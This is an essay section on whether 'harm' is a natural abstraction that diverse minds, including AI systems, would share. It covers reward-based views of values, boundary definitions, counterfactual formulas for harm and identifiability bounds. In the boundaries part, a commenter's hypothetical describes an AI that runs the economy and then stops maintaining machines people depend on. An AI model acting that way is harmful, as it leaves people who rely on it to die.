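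*Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* adds a test for whether a person has values to learn about. They do to the extent that one consistent valuation compactly describes many of their reward signals. Whether the signals fit such a description is an empirical question, and Wentworth and Lorell concede that a sceptic about values would be right if the signals did not fit. De Font Reaulx defends a similar view, called evidentialism, on which reward signals are evidence about a hidden quantity of basic value.

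The essay also distinguishes a change in values from a change in beliefs about them. Pregnancy can change a person's rewards for years, which counts as a change in values. Someone who pursues power and then feels squeamish about hurting people to get it may instead have discovered values they already had. The difference affects when a harm began. A job with long absences may harm a mother now, though it didn't before, if having a child changed her values, but it may have been harming her for years if she only discovered what she already valued.

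Reward signals at different times are separate observables, so a person's values could be redundant over them. The signals could also help to rule out the explanation in which everything is reversed, since a reward would normally count in favour of whatever produced it. But treating reward this way is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, although a modest one if the brain uses reward like this. Other people can't see the signals directly, so they usually have to rely on conduct.

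People also disagree about which signals to trust. A comment titled *reward is the evidence from which we learn about our values* describes a sadist who feels good when hurting people but doesn't endorse doing so and avoids it. The reward seems to support a value that the sadist rejects. Wentworth and Lorell would discount a drug rush because drugs are known to interfere with reward, much as a viewer would discount a half-blue picture because it suggests the television is broken. One commenter objected that some people simply say they like the drug, and that people tend to regard the urge as an intrusion when they dislike the idea of themselves taking the drug. If so, the same signals could support opposite conclusions about whether taking away someone's heroin harms them.

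### Whether harm needs a moral theory

The political philosopher Joseph Raz took the dependence on values further, holding that harm gets its specific meaning from the moral theory to which it belongs. Tahzib examines this view in *What is the Explanatory Role of the Harm Principle?* John Stuart Mill's harm principle allows the state to interfere with people's choices only to prevent harm to others. Raz held that someone can harm a person by failing in a duty to them, even if the failure leaves that person no worse off than before. On this view, deciding what is harmful requires first knowing what people owe each other.

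Tahzib defends a view of this kind and accepts that it leaves the harm principle with almost nothing to explain. When the state may forbid an act because it is harmful, the real explanation is the theory of duties that makes the act count as harmful. Joel Feinberg similarly called the harm principle a "mere empty receptacle" until someone supplies its moral content. Without a limit on that content, someone who believes that people have an interest in eternal salvation could call heresy harmful and cite the harm principle in support of an inquisition. Tahzib accepts that some limit is necessary and suggests that one option is to admit only theories that are at least minimally plausible.

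If Raz is right about harm in general, the concept is relative to the observer, or at least to the observer's moral theory. Minds with different theories would then share the concept only if they eventually agreed about morality. This would make harm much less likely than poison to be a natural abstraction.

Raz's account fits harm as a reason for laws better than it fits harm in general. A flood can harm a farmer, and a wolf can harm a sheep, without either violating a duty. His argument also relies on interests, because the government's duty to provide good options comes from people's interest in a valuable and autonomous life. The moral theory determines which interests other people must protect, but an observer could identify at least some of those interests without the theory.

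The inquisitor and the liberal may also share a concept of harm. If heresy led to eternal torment, nearly everyone would agree that spreading it was harmful. The two disagree mainly about what happens after death. Their concepts of harm would differ if the inquisitor thought that heresy was bad for people regardless of what they ever felt, wanted or lost.

### Young's impossibility theorem

Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, argues that nobody can specify harm completely for an AI system. Let O be the true classification of situations as harmful or harmless, and S the information in the system's specification. The information that they share is the uncertainty about O minus whatever uncertainty remains for someone who knows S:

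I(O; S) = H(O) − H(O | S)

Young's theorem is that if O is external to the specification S, the mutual information I(O; S) is less than the entropy H(O). Because O is external, it contains information that S lacks. But a complete specification would determine O, and so would lack no information about it. Therefore, no complete specification exists.

The first step assumes the conclusion if "external" means that O contains information that S lacks. That means H(O | S) > 0, which by the formula above is equivalent to I(O; S) < H(O). If "external" means that harm exists outside the specification, the first step is false. A coin under a cup is external to a card that records which side is up, but if the card is always right, it contains the full bit of information about the coin. Young compares a specification to a map, which can't contain everything about the territory. But O is only a classification,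 and a map can classify without error, for example by showing which stations lie north of a river.

Young proposes to test the inequality by using people's disagreement about harm as a measure of H(O). In an imaginary set of 1,000 medical cases, H(O) is 0.8 bits and a system's predictions capture 0.4 bits of it. This gap would show that the system is imperfect, but it wouldn't establish that every system must be. The version Young offers for testing, I(O; S) ≤ H(O), holds for any two variables, so no measurement could refute it. Disagreement is also a poor measure of H(O), because people can disagree about a question that has a definite answer.

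The paper also discusses the ambiguity of the word "harm", which might mean physical injury, distress or financial loss, and people weigh these differently. Young calls the uncertainty over such meanings *semantic entropy* and conjectures that no formal system can guarantee success when it is above zero. The supporting argument infers from O's uncertainty that a specification must miss something about O, but the coin and the card are again counterexamples. A speaker can reduce the ambiguity by saying which meaning they intend.

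The paper's examples are more convincing than its proof. Amputating a limb to save a life and giving chemotherapy that prolongs life but makes it worse are hard to classify as harmful or not, and a fixed list of harmful acts would handle them badly. A triage doctor may have to choose between treating five patients with moderate injuries and one with a severe injury. Even knowing exactly how waiting would harm each patient would not settle which choice does less harm, because it is hard to add up harms to different people.

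If harm is only a list of cases, no finite specification could cover an endless supply of new ones, which would be a stronger argument for Young's conclusion. If harm is instead a relation between events and interests, a specification could state the relation and require the system to find out the interests. The specification might still fail because the system can't find them out, but Young's theorem doesn't show that it must.

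### Defining harm without interests

One possible definition of harm, the violation of a boundary, would avoid all these difficulties because it doesn't mention interests. In *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (October 2022), the AI researcher Andrew Critch divides the world into a living system's interior, its environment and a boundary between them, such as a cell membrane. The boundary has a passive part, through which the environment affects the system, and an active part, through which the system acts. Together, the interior and the boundary make decisions that maintain this arrangement.

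Write V for the interior, A and P for the active and passive parts of the boundary, and E for the environment. V′ and A′ are the interior and the active part a moment later. Critch measures intrusion, which he calls infiltration, by how much the environment tells us about what happens next inside the system, beyond what the system's own present state reveals:

I(V′, A′ ; E | V, A, P)

If there is no infiltration, every outside influence passes through the passive boundary, so the boundary mediates between inside and outside in much the same sense as in the mediation condition. Critch calls such a boundary an approximate directed Markov blanket. The definition uses only information and causes, so an alien could apply it without knowing what is good for anyone. *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* quotes Critch as saying he aims to treat boundaries as more fundamental than preferences.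 In Lakin and davidad (2024), *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, davidad says his ultimate goal is to formalise rules against doing harm, disrespecting autonomy and, most ambitiously, excluding humans from cooperation.

Surgery is an immediate problem, as davidad himself points out. A surgeon cuts through a patient's skin to remove a tumour, and an overzealous guardian of boundaries would stop the operation. Critch answers that a crossing is not a violation if it accords with the organism's own decision rule. He imagines two single-celled organisms, Alex and Bailey, that open their boundaries to exchange DNA. If Alex lets Bailey's decision rule operate and Bailey opens up as a result, Alex has not violated Bailey's boundary.

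This works for a patient who has agreed to the operation, but a patient left unconscious by a car crash can't agree to emergency surgery, even though it usually benefits them. People can also consent to something that harms them. A commenter on *Boundary Violations vs Boundary Dissolution* asks how the theory would treat someone who convinces another person to accept a vaccine. A poisoner might get the same consent by calling the poison a vaccine. Critch's definition can count a lethal injection as a violation, because the injection destroys the system that makes the person's decisions. It is less clear how the definition would count a drug that makes a person miserable but leaves their decision-making intact.

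Other harms involve no infiltration. A swindler's words reach the victim through the eyes and ears, which belong to the passive boundary, and the victim then decides to hand over the money. A defamatory article may never reach the person it defames. Cancer starts inside the boundary, and the compilation notes that davidad's approach would therefore protect people from violence and pandemics but probably not from cancer.

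Neglect is the clearest counterexample. A parent who stops feeding an infant crosses no boundary, but the infant starves. In the comments on the compilation, someone imagines an AI system that runs the whole economy until people have forgotten how to do so, then stops maintaining the machines that keep them alive. People would die without the system crossing anyone's boundaries. The reply is that if the system had promised its support, breaking that promise would be stealing from people, but this doesn't cover the infant, who has no agreement with its parents.

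Davidad's own proposals deal with deprivation separately. According to *«Boundaries» for formalizing an MVP morality*, he once suggested a "night watchman", an AI system that would guarantee everyone a basic level of security. It would measure its success by how far any citizen's boundaries were violated and how far any citizen fell short of a baseline of natural resources. He also agreed with Lakin that designers would probably have to specify things like clean air and clean water separately. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) addresses deprivation more directly, with a formal model of care in which failing to serve an active need counts as a lapse. All three additions depend on some view of what people need, so they make harm depend on interests again.

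Boundaries may also depend on the observer. One commenter on Lakin and davidad's exchange pointed out that property rights vary with culture and law, and asked when a fetus acquires its own boundary. The commenter also asked how much of a toxin one may give someone before it counts as a violation, given that everyone breathes out carbon dioxide and many people serve alcohol. A toxicologist could answer by studying what each dose does to the body, but would need a view about which effects are bad for the person.

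Boundaries may still be useful for safety. Davidad wanted a minimal rule that would keep people alive, and thought boundaries were much less ambitious than human values. Much of this work dates from a period when, by his later account, he took systems like the game-playing program AlphaZero as strong evidence that strategic ability can exist without moral ability. On that assumption, a rule that requires no moral understanding is attractive. Used as a definition of harm, though, the rule would count emergency surgery as harm but not a parent letting a child starve. To say that the parent harmed the child by doing nothing, one has to compare the child's condition with something else, such as how the child would have been if fed.

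## What an outcome must be compared with to count as harm

Parents who refuse to feed an infant harm it, but parents in a famine who have no food to give do not, even if their infant is just as hungry and has the same interests. The verdicts differ because an observer compares each infant's condition with what it would have been if the parents had done something else they could have done. A verdict of harm therefore depends on this baseline as well as on the infant's interests.

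### Worse than otherwise, worse than before, or badly off

Most philosophers start from the *counterfactual comparative account*. As Hanna (2015) states it in *Harm*, an event is overall harmful for someone if that person is better off in the closest possible world where the event doesn't occur. That world is the one that differs least from ours apart from the missing event. If the stranger in the bar hadn't thrown his punch, the man's cheekbone would be intact, so the punch harmed him.

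Suppose, however, that Batman dies of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him anyway, so the account implies that the heart attack did him no harm. Philosophers call this *pre-emption*, because one cause acts before another can. The account also has trouble with failures to benefit. If Batman thinks of giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them, Robin is worse off than if he had received them, yet most people wouldn't say that Batman harmed him.

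A further difficulty, the *non-identity problem*, concerns people who would not otherwise exist. Suppose a woman takes a medicine that will give any child she conceives this month a painful illness, and she conceives anyway. If she had waited, she would have had a different child, and this one would never have existed. So, provided that this child's life is worth living, the child is no worse off than if the woman had waited. Klocksiem (2012), in *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm*, counts this among five serious objections to the account but still defends the account.

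The *temporal account* compares people with how they were before. It gives the right result for Batman and Robin, since Batman was alive before the heart attack and Robin had no clubs to lose. But a pharmacist who swaps a patient's antibiotics for sugar pills harms the patient, even if the patient stays exactly as ill as before. The account also does not apply to a child who has been ill since conception. *What it means for an event to harm* develops a version in which the event must also cause the harm. Without this requirement, a drug that slows a fatal cancer would count as harming the patient, who gets worse while taking it but not because of it.

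A *non-comparative account* needs no baseline. According to Elizabeth Harman, one harms people by causing them pain, discomfort, disease, deformity, disability or death. This gives the expected verdicts on Batman, Robin and the sick child. But Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, point out that a thief who steals half of someone's lottery winnings harms the winner, who is still doing very well. Gardner (2014) also finds the account inadequate, but argues that harm may still explain what is wrong in non-identity cases.

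### Bradley's case for giving up on harm

Ben Bradley proposed seven requirements for a theory of harm and thought that no existing theory met them all. In "Doing Away with Harm" (2012), he concluded that the notion of harm is a "Frankensteinian jumble" and that philosophers should replace it with better-behaved notions. Rabenberg (2015), in *Harm*, finds five of these requirements unobjectionable, including the requirement that a theory fit the data. Johansson and Risberg (2022), in *A Simple Analysis of Harm*, still describe the main accounts as facing "seemingly lethal counterexamples".

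If Bradley is right, the word "harm" may be like "jade", which names two different minerals. A mind without human concerns could have separate concepts for being worse off than before, being worse off than one would otherwise have been, and being in a bad state, but no concept that combines them.

Feit (2023), in *Bad things*, defends and extends the counterfactual account. He deals with pre-emption by considering events together. If neither the heart attack nor the cannonball had occurred, Batman would have lived, so the two events together harm him. The account still implies that the heart attack alone did not harm him. Feit has also argued that harm matters less to morality than philosophers usually assume, which would make such odd verdicts less of a problem. *Feit on the normative importance of harm* (2023) argues that this defence fails.

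Other accounts change what an outcome is compared with. *The Question-Centered Account of Harm and Benefit* would count only the alternatives relevant to the question a situation raises. *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm* (2025) discusses Immerman's proposal to compare what someone did with their having done nothing to the affected party. On this proposal, a parent who lets an infant starve seems not to have harmed the infant, since the parent did nothing.

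The dispute is some evidence that people share a concept of harm. Philosophers on all sides agree that the heart attack harmed Batman and that Batman didn't harm Robin, and they reject definitions that imply otherwise. They could hardly argue this way if each meant something different by "harm". People may share a concept that nobody has managed to define, as with "tree". But they also share a biology and much of their culture, so their agreement is only weak evidence that other kinds of minds would have the same concept.

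### Two treatments with the same survival rate

Richens and colleagues turn the counterfactual account into a formula. They describe the world with a structural causal model, which calculates each variable from its causes and a noise term for everything the model leaves out. They work out what would have happened to a patient under another treatment by changing the treatment in the model and keeping the patient's noise terms the same.

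Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom die of the disease. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the remaining 20%, who are allergic to it. With either treatment, 80% survive. But half of the patients killed by treatment 2 would have survived untreated, so it harms 10% of patients. Treatment 1 harms none, because everyone who dies after receiving it would also have died without it.

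In the formula, *a* is the action taken, *ā* the default action used for comparison, *x* the context and *y* the actual outcome. U is the utility for the affected party. The harm is

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}

where the sum runs over every outcome y* that the default action might have produced. The formula averages how much better off the person would have been, counting cases in which they would have been worse off as zero. Those cases go into a similar formula for benefit. Expected benefit minus expected harm equals the gain in expected utility over the default. If survival is worth 1 and death 0, both treatments gain 0.3 over no treatment. Treatment 1 does so with a benefit of 0.3 and no harm, and treatment 2 with a benefit of 0.4 and a harm of 0.1.

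An agent that maximises expected utility is indifferent between two actions with the same expected utility, even if one causes more harm. Richens and colleagues propose subtracting a multiple of the harm from the utility, so that the agent accepts harm only for a larger benefit. In their test on a statistical model of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, a dose slightly below the one with the greatest average effect reduced expected harm by 90% and the average effect by 2%.

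### Who decides what the default is

The formula requires someone to choose the default action. Suppose a patient dies after receiving no treatment. If a doctor had a duty to give treatment 1, Richens and colleagues take that treatment as the default, and the doctor's inaction has a positive expected harm. If a bystander with no such duty walked past, the default is no treatment and the harm is zero. The same thing happens to the patient's body in both cases. Harm measured this way therefore depends on duties, as Raz claims, because duties determine the default, even if interests can be identified without a moral theory.

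A complete causal model may not be enough to determine whether an act was harmful. Suppose a thief steals one dollar from a man and so prevents a second thief from stealing two. In another case, someone shoots a captive to spare him death by torture. Richens and colleagues give the two cases the same causal structure and the same ranking of outcomes, but judge that the thief harmed the man and the shooter did not harm the captive. They explain the difference by which effects they count. They ignore the theft's effect on the second thief but include the shot's effect on the torturer, because preventing the torture was the purpose of the shot.

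Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default *utility* instead of a default action. On their definition, an event harms someone if two conditions hold:

- the utility of the actual outcome is below the default; and
- the event, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

The event *strictly* harms the person if, in addition, the alternative would not have led to something even worse.

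Their test for causation allows one to hold some facts fixed while changing the event. The cannonball didn't in fact kill Batman, who was already dead. If one holds that fact fixed and removes the heart attack, he lives, so the heart attack caused his death and harmed him. Robin's case depends on the default. Normally he has no reason to expect golf clubs, but if he were Batman's caddy and received a set every season, going without would put him below the default. Similarly, a customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States but not in a country where waiters don't expect one.

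An observer can learn about tipping by watching customers, so a default set by custom is no great obstacle to a shared concept of harm. Euthanasia is a harder case. Beckers and colleagues suggest that people who disagree about whether a doctor harms a patient by ending a life of great pain disagree about the default. They regard this flexibility about defaults as an advantage of their definition, since it makes clear what the dispute is about. But it is a problem for the natural abstraction hypothesis, because two observers could agree about the patient, the drug and the causal structure and still disagree about whether the doctor harmed the patient.

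Similar disputes arise over which alternatives count. In another of their examples, a self-driving car swerves into a fence and injures its driver slightly, because it would otherwise have hit a stationary car and injured him badly. If hitting the fence and hitting the stationary car were the only options, the car harmed the driver but did not strictly harm him. The driver says the car should have alerted him and that he could then have avoided both collisions. If he is right and alerting him counts as an option, the car strictly harmed him.

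Each group gives an example in which the other's definition seems to give the wrong answer. Beckers and colleagues imagine a doctor who follows the guidelines and prescribes a medicine to which the patient has a terrible allergic reaction. Under the definition of Richens and colleagues, the doctor did no harm if following the guidelines is the default action. Richens and colleagues reply that the question is about the medicine's own effect, so the default should be no treatment. Their example is a soldier drowning in a river watched by two enemy marksmen. One will shoot him if his officer attempts a rescue, and the other will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank, and the second marksman kills the soldier. The definition of Beckers and colleagues keeps fixed the fact that the first marksman didn't fire, so it implies that the officer harmed the soldier, even though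 the soldier would have died whatever the officer did.

The definitions also differ on how many patients treatment 2 harms. If the model includes each patient's cause of death, Beckers and colleagues' causal test counts as harmed all of the 20% whom the treatment kills, including the half whom the disease would have killed anyway. Under Richens and colleagues' definition, the treatment harms 10%.

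Lawyers and philosophers disagree about the baseline too. Teng (2026), in *Loss Counterfactuals*, observes that private law seems to use different comparisons to work out a loss, depending on the claim and its circumstances. The philosopher Alastair Norcross holds that the comparison depends on context, while *Some Acts Really Harm* argues that the standard account can still classify some acts as harmful without qualification. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two actions and counts a person as harmed if the action that is better on average leaves that person worse off than the other action would. None of these baselines is mistaken, because each addresses a different question, and a mind could find only some of them useful.

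### Same death rates, different harm

Even observers who agree on a baseline may be unable to tell whether harm occurred. Suppose half of patients die with a treatment and half die without it. The treatment might have no effect, or it might kill everyone who would have lived and save everyone who would have died. The death rates will be equal as long as the treatment kills as many patients as it saves, so the share it kills could be anything from 0 to 50%.

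In general, if a share s₀ of patients survives without the treatment and s₁ with it, then

max(0, s₀ − s₁) ≤ h ≤ min(s₀, 1 − s₁)

*Trust Me, I'm a Doctor?* (2026) credits bounds of this kind to Tian and Pearl (2000). The range is 0 to 20% for both treatments with 80% survival, so death rates alone couldn't distinguish the harmless treatment from the harmful one. The figures of 0 and 10% come from the description of how the treatments work, and the 10% also assumes that allergic patients are as likely as anyone else to survive untreated.

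A larger trial would measure s₀ and s₁ more precisely, but each patient would still be either treated or not. As *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) explains, a trial therefore can't show which outcome with treatment belongs to the same person as which outcome without it. Richens and colleagues prove a more general result. If an action and the default both have uncertain outcomes, and neither is preferable in every case, there are environments that have the same outcome statistics for every action but differ in how much harm one action does. A learner that sees only outcomes can't tell these environments apart.

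The aripiprazole figures rely on an assumption of this kind. The calculation treats part of the random variation in a patient's response as identical at every dose, so it cancels out when doses are compared. If this variation were independent at each dose, the model would fit the same trial data but give a higher expected harm.

Now suppose Alice and Bob both know that half of patients die with the treatment and half die without it. Alice thinks the treatment does nothing, and Bob thinks it kills half and saves half. They agree about all the observables, as Wentworth and Lorell's theorems require, but they disagree about whether the treatment harmed the treated patients who die. In Bob's model it always did, so he can infer harm from the death of any treated patient. Alice's model contains the same information, as the theorems imply, but her variable is just "died after treatment", which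 she doesn't count as harm.

If both instead believe that *h* is 25%, then whether the treatment harmed a given treated patient has 0.81 bits of entropy. A death certificate reduces the average uncertainty to 0.5 bits, because survivors were not harmed and half of those who died were. Other traces of the death, such as a widow's memory, a hospital bill or a gravestone, reduce it no further, because they confirm that the patient died but don't indicate whether he would have lived without the treatment. Harm in the counterfactual sense therefore fails the redundancy condition.

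The same gap limits what people can learn about an AI system's beliefs. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* considers an agent that correctly predicts the effects of its decisions. An observer who knows those effects can only bound the agent's estimate of the harm. When both survival rates are one half, the bounds are again 0 and 50%. The paper finds that the agent's beliefs about counterfactual fairness are even harder to infer, since any behaviour is compatible with the agent believing that its decision is perfectly fair.

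There may be no fact for Alice and Bob to disagree about. Adam Wingårdh argues, in a paper summarised in LSE's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026), that in most standard cases of harm it is neither true that the victim would have been better off otherwise nor true that he would not have been. For example, whether a patient would have lived without the treatment might depend on chance events in his body that never took place. Wingårdh takes this as an objection to counterfactual accounts rather than to the concept of harm, because the victims clearly have been harmed.

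### What knowledge of mechanism can settle

Doctors know more than the overall death rates, and what they know can narrow the range of *h*. Suppose a blood test divides the patients in the 50/50 example into two equal groups. In one group 90% die whether or not they have the treatment, and in the other 10% do. The treatment can then harm at most 10% of each group, so *h* is between 0 and 10% overall. Suppose instead that 90% of the first group die with the treatment and 10% without it, and that these rates are reversed in the second group. Then *h* is between 40% and 50%, although the overall death rates are the same as in the first case.

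The test would have to be perfect to settle *h* exactly. According to *Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning* (2025), even a randomised trial generally can't identify the rate of harm unless the patients' measured characteristics perfectly predict the outcome either with the treatment or without it. In *Counterfactual Harm*, Sawant and Stensrud (2025) expect such characteristics to help less when the outcome has many possible values. Researchers can narrow the range further by assuming that people who would do well without a treatment also tend to do well with it. In its strictest form, this assumption makes *h* zero in the 50/50 example, but no experiment can test it.

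Doctors' choices also provide information about how many people a treatment harms. *Trust Me, I'm a Doctor?* points out that an ideal doctor would treat only those whom the treatment helps. Compared with treating everyone, this would save exactly the people whom the treatment harms. If 50% of patients survive when everyone is treated, but 70% of similar patients survive when doctors use their own judgement, the treatment would kill at least 20% of patients.

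In many ordinary cases the range is narrow from the start. Suppose a hard punch breaks the cheekbones of 30% of the men it hits, and 0.1% of them would have broken a cheekbone that evening anyway. By the same bounds, the punch is responsible for a fracture in between 29.9% and 30% of the men, which is more than 99% of the fractures. We can therefore tell that the stranger harmed the man in the bar without knowing exactly how bones break. The argument from unobservable counterfactuals is strong when the bad outcome is common anyway, as with a dangerous disease, but has little force when the outcome would otherwise be rare. It would otherwise be rare in most of the central cases of harm, which matter most for a natural abstraction.

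### Doing without the counterfactual

Sawant and Stensrud prefer what they call *interventionist harm*, which compares average utility with and without a treatment. A trial can measure the outcomes needed for this comparison, so Alice and Bob would agree that the treatment in the 50/50 example does no harm.

Their argument against the counterfactual definition is an imaginary example about latent tuberculosis, in which the best outcome is a cure without side effects and the worst is death:

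| Treatment | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| None | 1/6 die, 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 are cured with side effects, 1/2 develop extensively resistant tuberculosis |
| Weak antibiotics | 1/6 are cured without side effects, 5/6 develop multidrug-resistant tuberculosis |

In one example, latent tuberculosis is better than multidrug-resistant tuberculosis, which is better than extensively resistant tuberculosis. Strong antibiotics leave between 1/2 and 2/3 of patients better off than no treatment would, and weak antibiotics leave between 1/2 and 2/3 better off than strong ones would. Yet weak antibiotics leave between 2/3 and 5/6 worse off than no treatment would. A doctor who started with no treatment and always switched to a treatment that helped at least as many patients as it harmed would end up giving weak antibiotics, which harm most patients compared with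 no treatment. This happens because the definition of harm in the example counts how many people are worse off but ignores by how much.

Ranking options by average utility can't produce a cycle like this, but the ranking depends on the utilities chosen. If the six possible outcomes are worth 1 to 6, all three options average 3.5. Sawant and Stensrud give one set of utilities that makes strong antibiotics the best option and no treatment the worst, and another that reverses the order. Interventionist harm also counts the two treatments with 80% survival as equally harmless, and it applies to groups of patients, so it doesn't determine whether a treatment killed a particular patient.

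An autopsy might answer her question. If it finds an allergic reaction, treatment 2 killed him, even though nobody can say whether the disease would have done so later. Beckers and colleagues' definition requires only a default and this kind of fact about how he died. A process that took place in his body can leave traces, unlike a life he might have had. Harm in their sense is therefore more likely than counterfactual harm to be redundant, as long as observers agree on the default.

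Non-comparative harm avoids the problem more completely, because pain, disease and disability are conditions a person is actually in. A patient's groans, pulse and medical notes can all carry information about pain without showing what would have happened otherwise. But under Harman's definition, one harms people by *causing* such states, and Richens and colleagues object that causation brings the counterfactual comparison back. A mind could learn to recognise suffering from its traces and still be unable to tell whether a doctor harmed a patient who might have suffered anyway.

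## Whether the observer's own goals decide which concepts it forms

Observers who choose different baselines can disagree about harm even when they agree about everything that happened. People can recognise a tree without choosing a baseline, so harm seems to depend on the observer in a way that "tree" does not. Some critics of the natural abstraction hypothesis reject this contrast because they think every concept depends on what the observer can sense, how much it can remember and what it wants. If they are right, neither harm nor "tree" is a natural abstraction in Wentworth's sense.

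### Pressure and the position of one molecule

The pressure, volume and temperature of a gas are standard examples of natural abstractions. Suppose, however, that an observer cares only about where one particular molecule will be in an hour. At any given pressure, that molecule could be almost anywhere in the gas. A critic can say that pressure is useless to this observer, and that it seems natural to people only because they care about large-scale things, such as whether a tyre is flat.

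Wentworth answers that the observer has less choice than this suggests. Collisions magnify tiny differences so quickly that no realistic measurement made now would help to locate the molecule in an hour. Once the observer knows the pressure, volume and temperature, its other measurements add practically nothing to the forecast, though it is free to keep even less information. If it cares only about the tenth digit of the molecule's position, it can't do better than guessing, so no summary would help.

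This answer assumes that measurements are imprecise. An observer with extremely precise instruments could follow the molecule for a while, and the three numbers would then omit something useful. Wentworth accepts that natural abstractions depend on the observer to this extent, because they summarise what an observer can detect. However, capable minds can extend their senses, as people did when they built thermal cameras to detect infrared light they can't see.

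Physicists also have to make an arbitrary choice when they define the entropy of a gas in terms of its molecules. They count the arrangements compatible with its large-scale state, but positions and speeds vary continuously, so the count is infinite unless they divide the possibilities into cells of some chosen size. For an ordinary gas, changing that size only adds a constant to the entropy and leaves the temperature the same. Critics infer from the choice that the large-scale description isn't simply there for any observer to find, but the example shows that an observer's choices can enter into a theory without affecting the concepts that matter. For harm, we need to know how much the concept changes from one observer to another.

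### What a summary has to leave out

Princeton University's *I am, myself, a lossy compression* distinguishes two ways of making data smaller. Lossless compression, as in a zip file, removes repetition but preserves enough to recover the original exactly. Lossy compression, as in a JPEG image, discards some information to save more space.

Lossless compression doesn't require goals. In a given programming language, every file has a shortest complete description, whatever anyone wants to do with it. Lossy compression requires deciding what to discard, and the right decision may depend on what the result is for. All everyday concepts are lossy, because no mind can store a complete description of even a single street.

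Suppose an observer of the street can store one bit about each passer-by, either whether the person is injured or whether their coat has an even number of buttons. If each is equally likely to be true or false, both provide one bit, so the amount of information gives no reason to prefer either. The choice would then depend on the observer's goal, so an ambulance crew would record injuries and someone surveying coat buttons would record the buttons.

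Wentworth replies that some information is relevant to many things in many places, and therefore to most goals. Suppose the observer will later face one of 100 equally likely yes-or-no questions about the person, such as whether they will be at work tomorrow. Knowing about the injury settles 30 of these questions, and knowing about the buttons settles one. If the observer guesses whenever it doesn't know, it will answer correctly 65% of the time if it stores the injury and 50.5% of the time if it stores the buttons. It should store the buttons only if it already expects to be asked about them.

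Biologists write DNA as a sequence of the letters A, C, G and T. This ignores the position of every atom, but it is useful for tracing ancestry, diagnosing disease and designing drugs. One could also reduce each sequence to a short scrambled code, like those computers use to check that a file hasn't changed. The code would be useful for checking whether two sequences were identical, and for very little else.

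The weakness of this reply is that someone has to say which questions are likely. In the example of falls and sales, suppose an observer is equally likely to be asked whether an event was harmful, whether it was a fall, or which side of the useless grouping it was on. The observer then has no reason to store the answer about harm rather than either of the others. People can also invent any number of questions that a given concept helps to answer, so counting them doesn't show that the concept is natural.

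Wentworth can respond that the world determines which questions come up. He compares an agent's situation to a game in which the players learn only late in the game what counts as winning. Until then, it helps all of them to gather resources, information and general-purpose tools. A mind with this sort of goal benefits from learning many abstractions and picking up new ones quickly, which Wentworth regards as general intelligence. He expects any AI system capable enough to be dangerous to have this ability.

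This makes it plausible that minds with very different goals would share concepts like solid object and heat, because solid objects and heat affect almost any goal. Injury settled 30 of the 100 questions only because all 100 were about people. Most of the universe has no people or other animals, so hardly any question there depends on whether something was harmed. Wentworth's reply therefore supports the modelling reading of the hypothesis, on which any mind that models humans would form the concept, much more than the universal reading, on which any capable mind would.

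### A game with two sets of goals

In *Abstractions are not Natural* (2024), Alfred Harwood tries to isolate the effect of goals. He argues that when minds share concepts, it is almost entirely because they have similar senses, surroundings, limits and goals. A system with a black-and-white camera has no reason to form the concept "blue", and a tarantula that attends lectures on Bulgarian history won't acquire the concept of Bulgaria.

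His example is a game on a six-by-six board of black and white squares. A player moves a cursor around the board and can change the colour of the square it is on. Player A gets a point for every black square in the top half and every white square in the bottom half. Player B gets a point for every white square in the outer ring and every black square in the middle. A player with enough memory could store a separate instruction for each square. But if the players' programs have to be short, A needs the concepts of the top and bottom halves, and B needs those of the ring and the middle. The players have the same board, senses and memory, but their different goals lead them to different concepts.

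These concepts are unrelated. Each half of the board contains ten of the ring's 20 squares, so knowing which half a square is in gives no information about whether it is in the ring.

A defender of the hypothesis agreed in a reply that capable minds with different goals and limits should still converge, and that their failure to converge would be strong evidence against it. But convergence requires goals and an environment that reward general abilities, which Harwood's board does not. In a richer world, a mind could avoid natural abstractions by simulating every particle, but this would take far too much computation. It could also use a summary that takes little computation but doesn't fit the world, and then its predictions would be wrong. On this view, a less capable mind may use only some of the natural abstractions, but efficient and accurate reasoning always relies on them.

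Another commenter suggested putting both players on the same board. A and B want different colours on 18 of the 36 squares, ten in the top half and eight in the bottom. B will keep undoing A's work on these squares, and A's own concepts hardly help it predict which squares B will change. A therefore has a reason to learn the concept of the ring, even though its score doesn't depend on the ring.

This version of the game illustrates the modelling reading. The ring matters to A only because B is playing. For the universal reading to be true, harm would have to be more like the edge of the board, which limits every player's moves whatever their goals.

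Harwood also reports Alex Altair's suggestion to measure how far a mind's goals have to change before its concepts change much. For harm, the answer depends on the kind of change. A player who wanted the top half white and the bottom half black would have exactly the opposite goal to A but would use the same concepts. Likewise, a torturer and a doctor have opposite goals but both need the concept of harm. A mind that doesn't care about people either way is the most likely to lack it.

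### Convergence that may not last

Kulveit's *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* falls between Harwood's and Wentworth's positions because it attributes shared concepts to shared data and pressures. Some pressures are nearly universal. For example, computation always uses energy, so every learner benefits from compressing its data. Others are more local, such as having eyes or living among objects about a metre across. By analogy, sharks and dolphins have similar bodies partly because both have a spine, while squid, which hunt in the same water without one, look quite different.

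A learner's data also cover only part of the world. Photographs record roughly the light that human eyes can see, and people mostly photograph things that interest them. Two image classifiers may both learn the concept "chair" only because they were trained on similar photographs. A system trained only on simulations of proteins or galaxies might have no concept of a chair or of harm.

Kulveit's main evidence that shared concepts can be fragile is a classifier that mistakes a slightly altered apple for a toaster. This kind of failure doesn't require an attacker. If someone adjusts an image to make the classifier as confident as possible that it shows an apple, the image stops looking like an apple to people.

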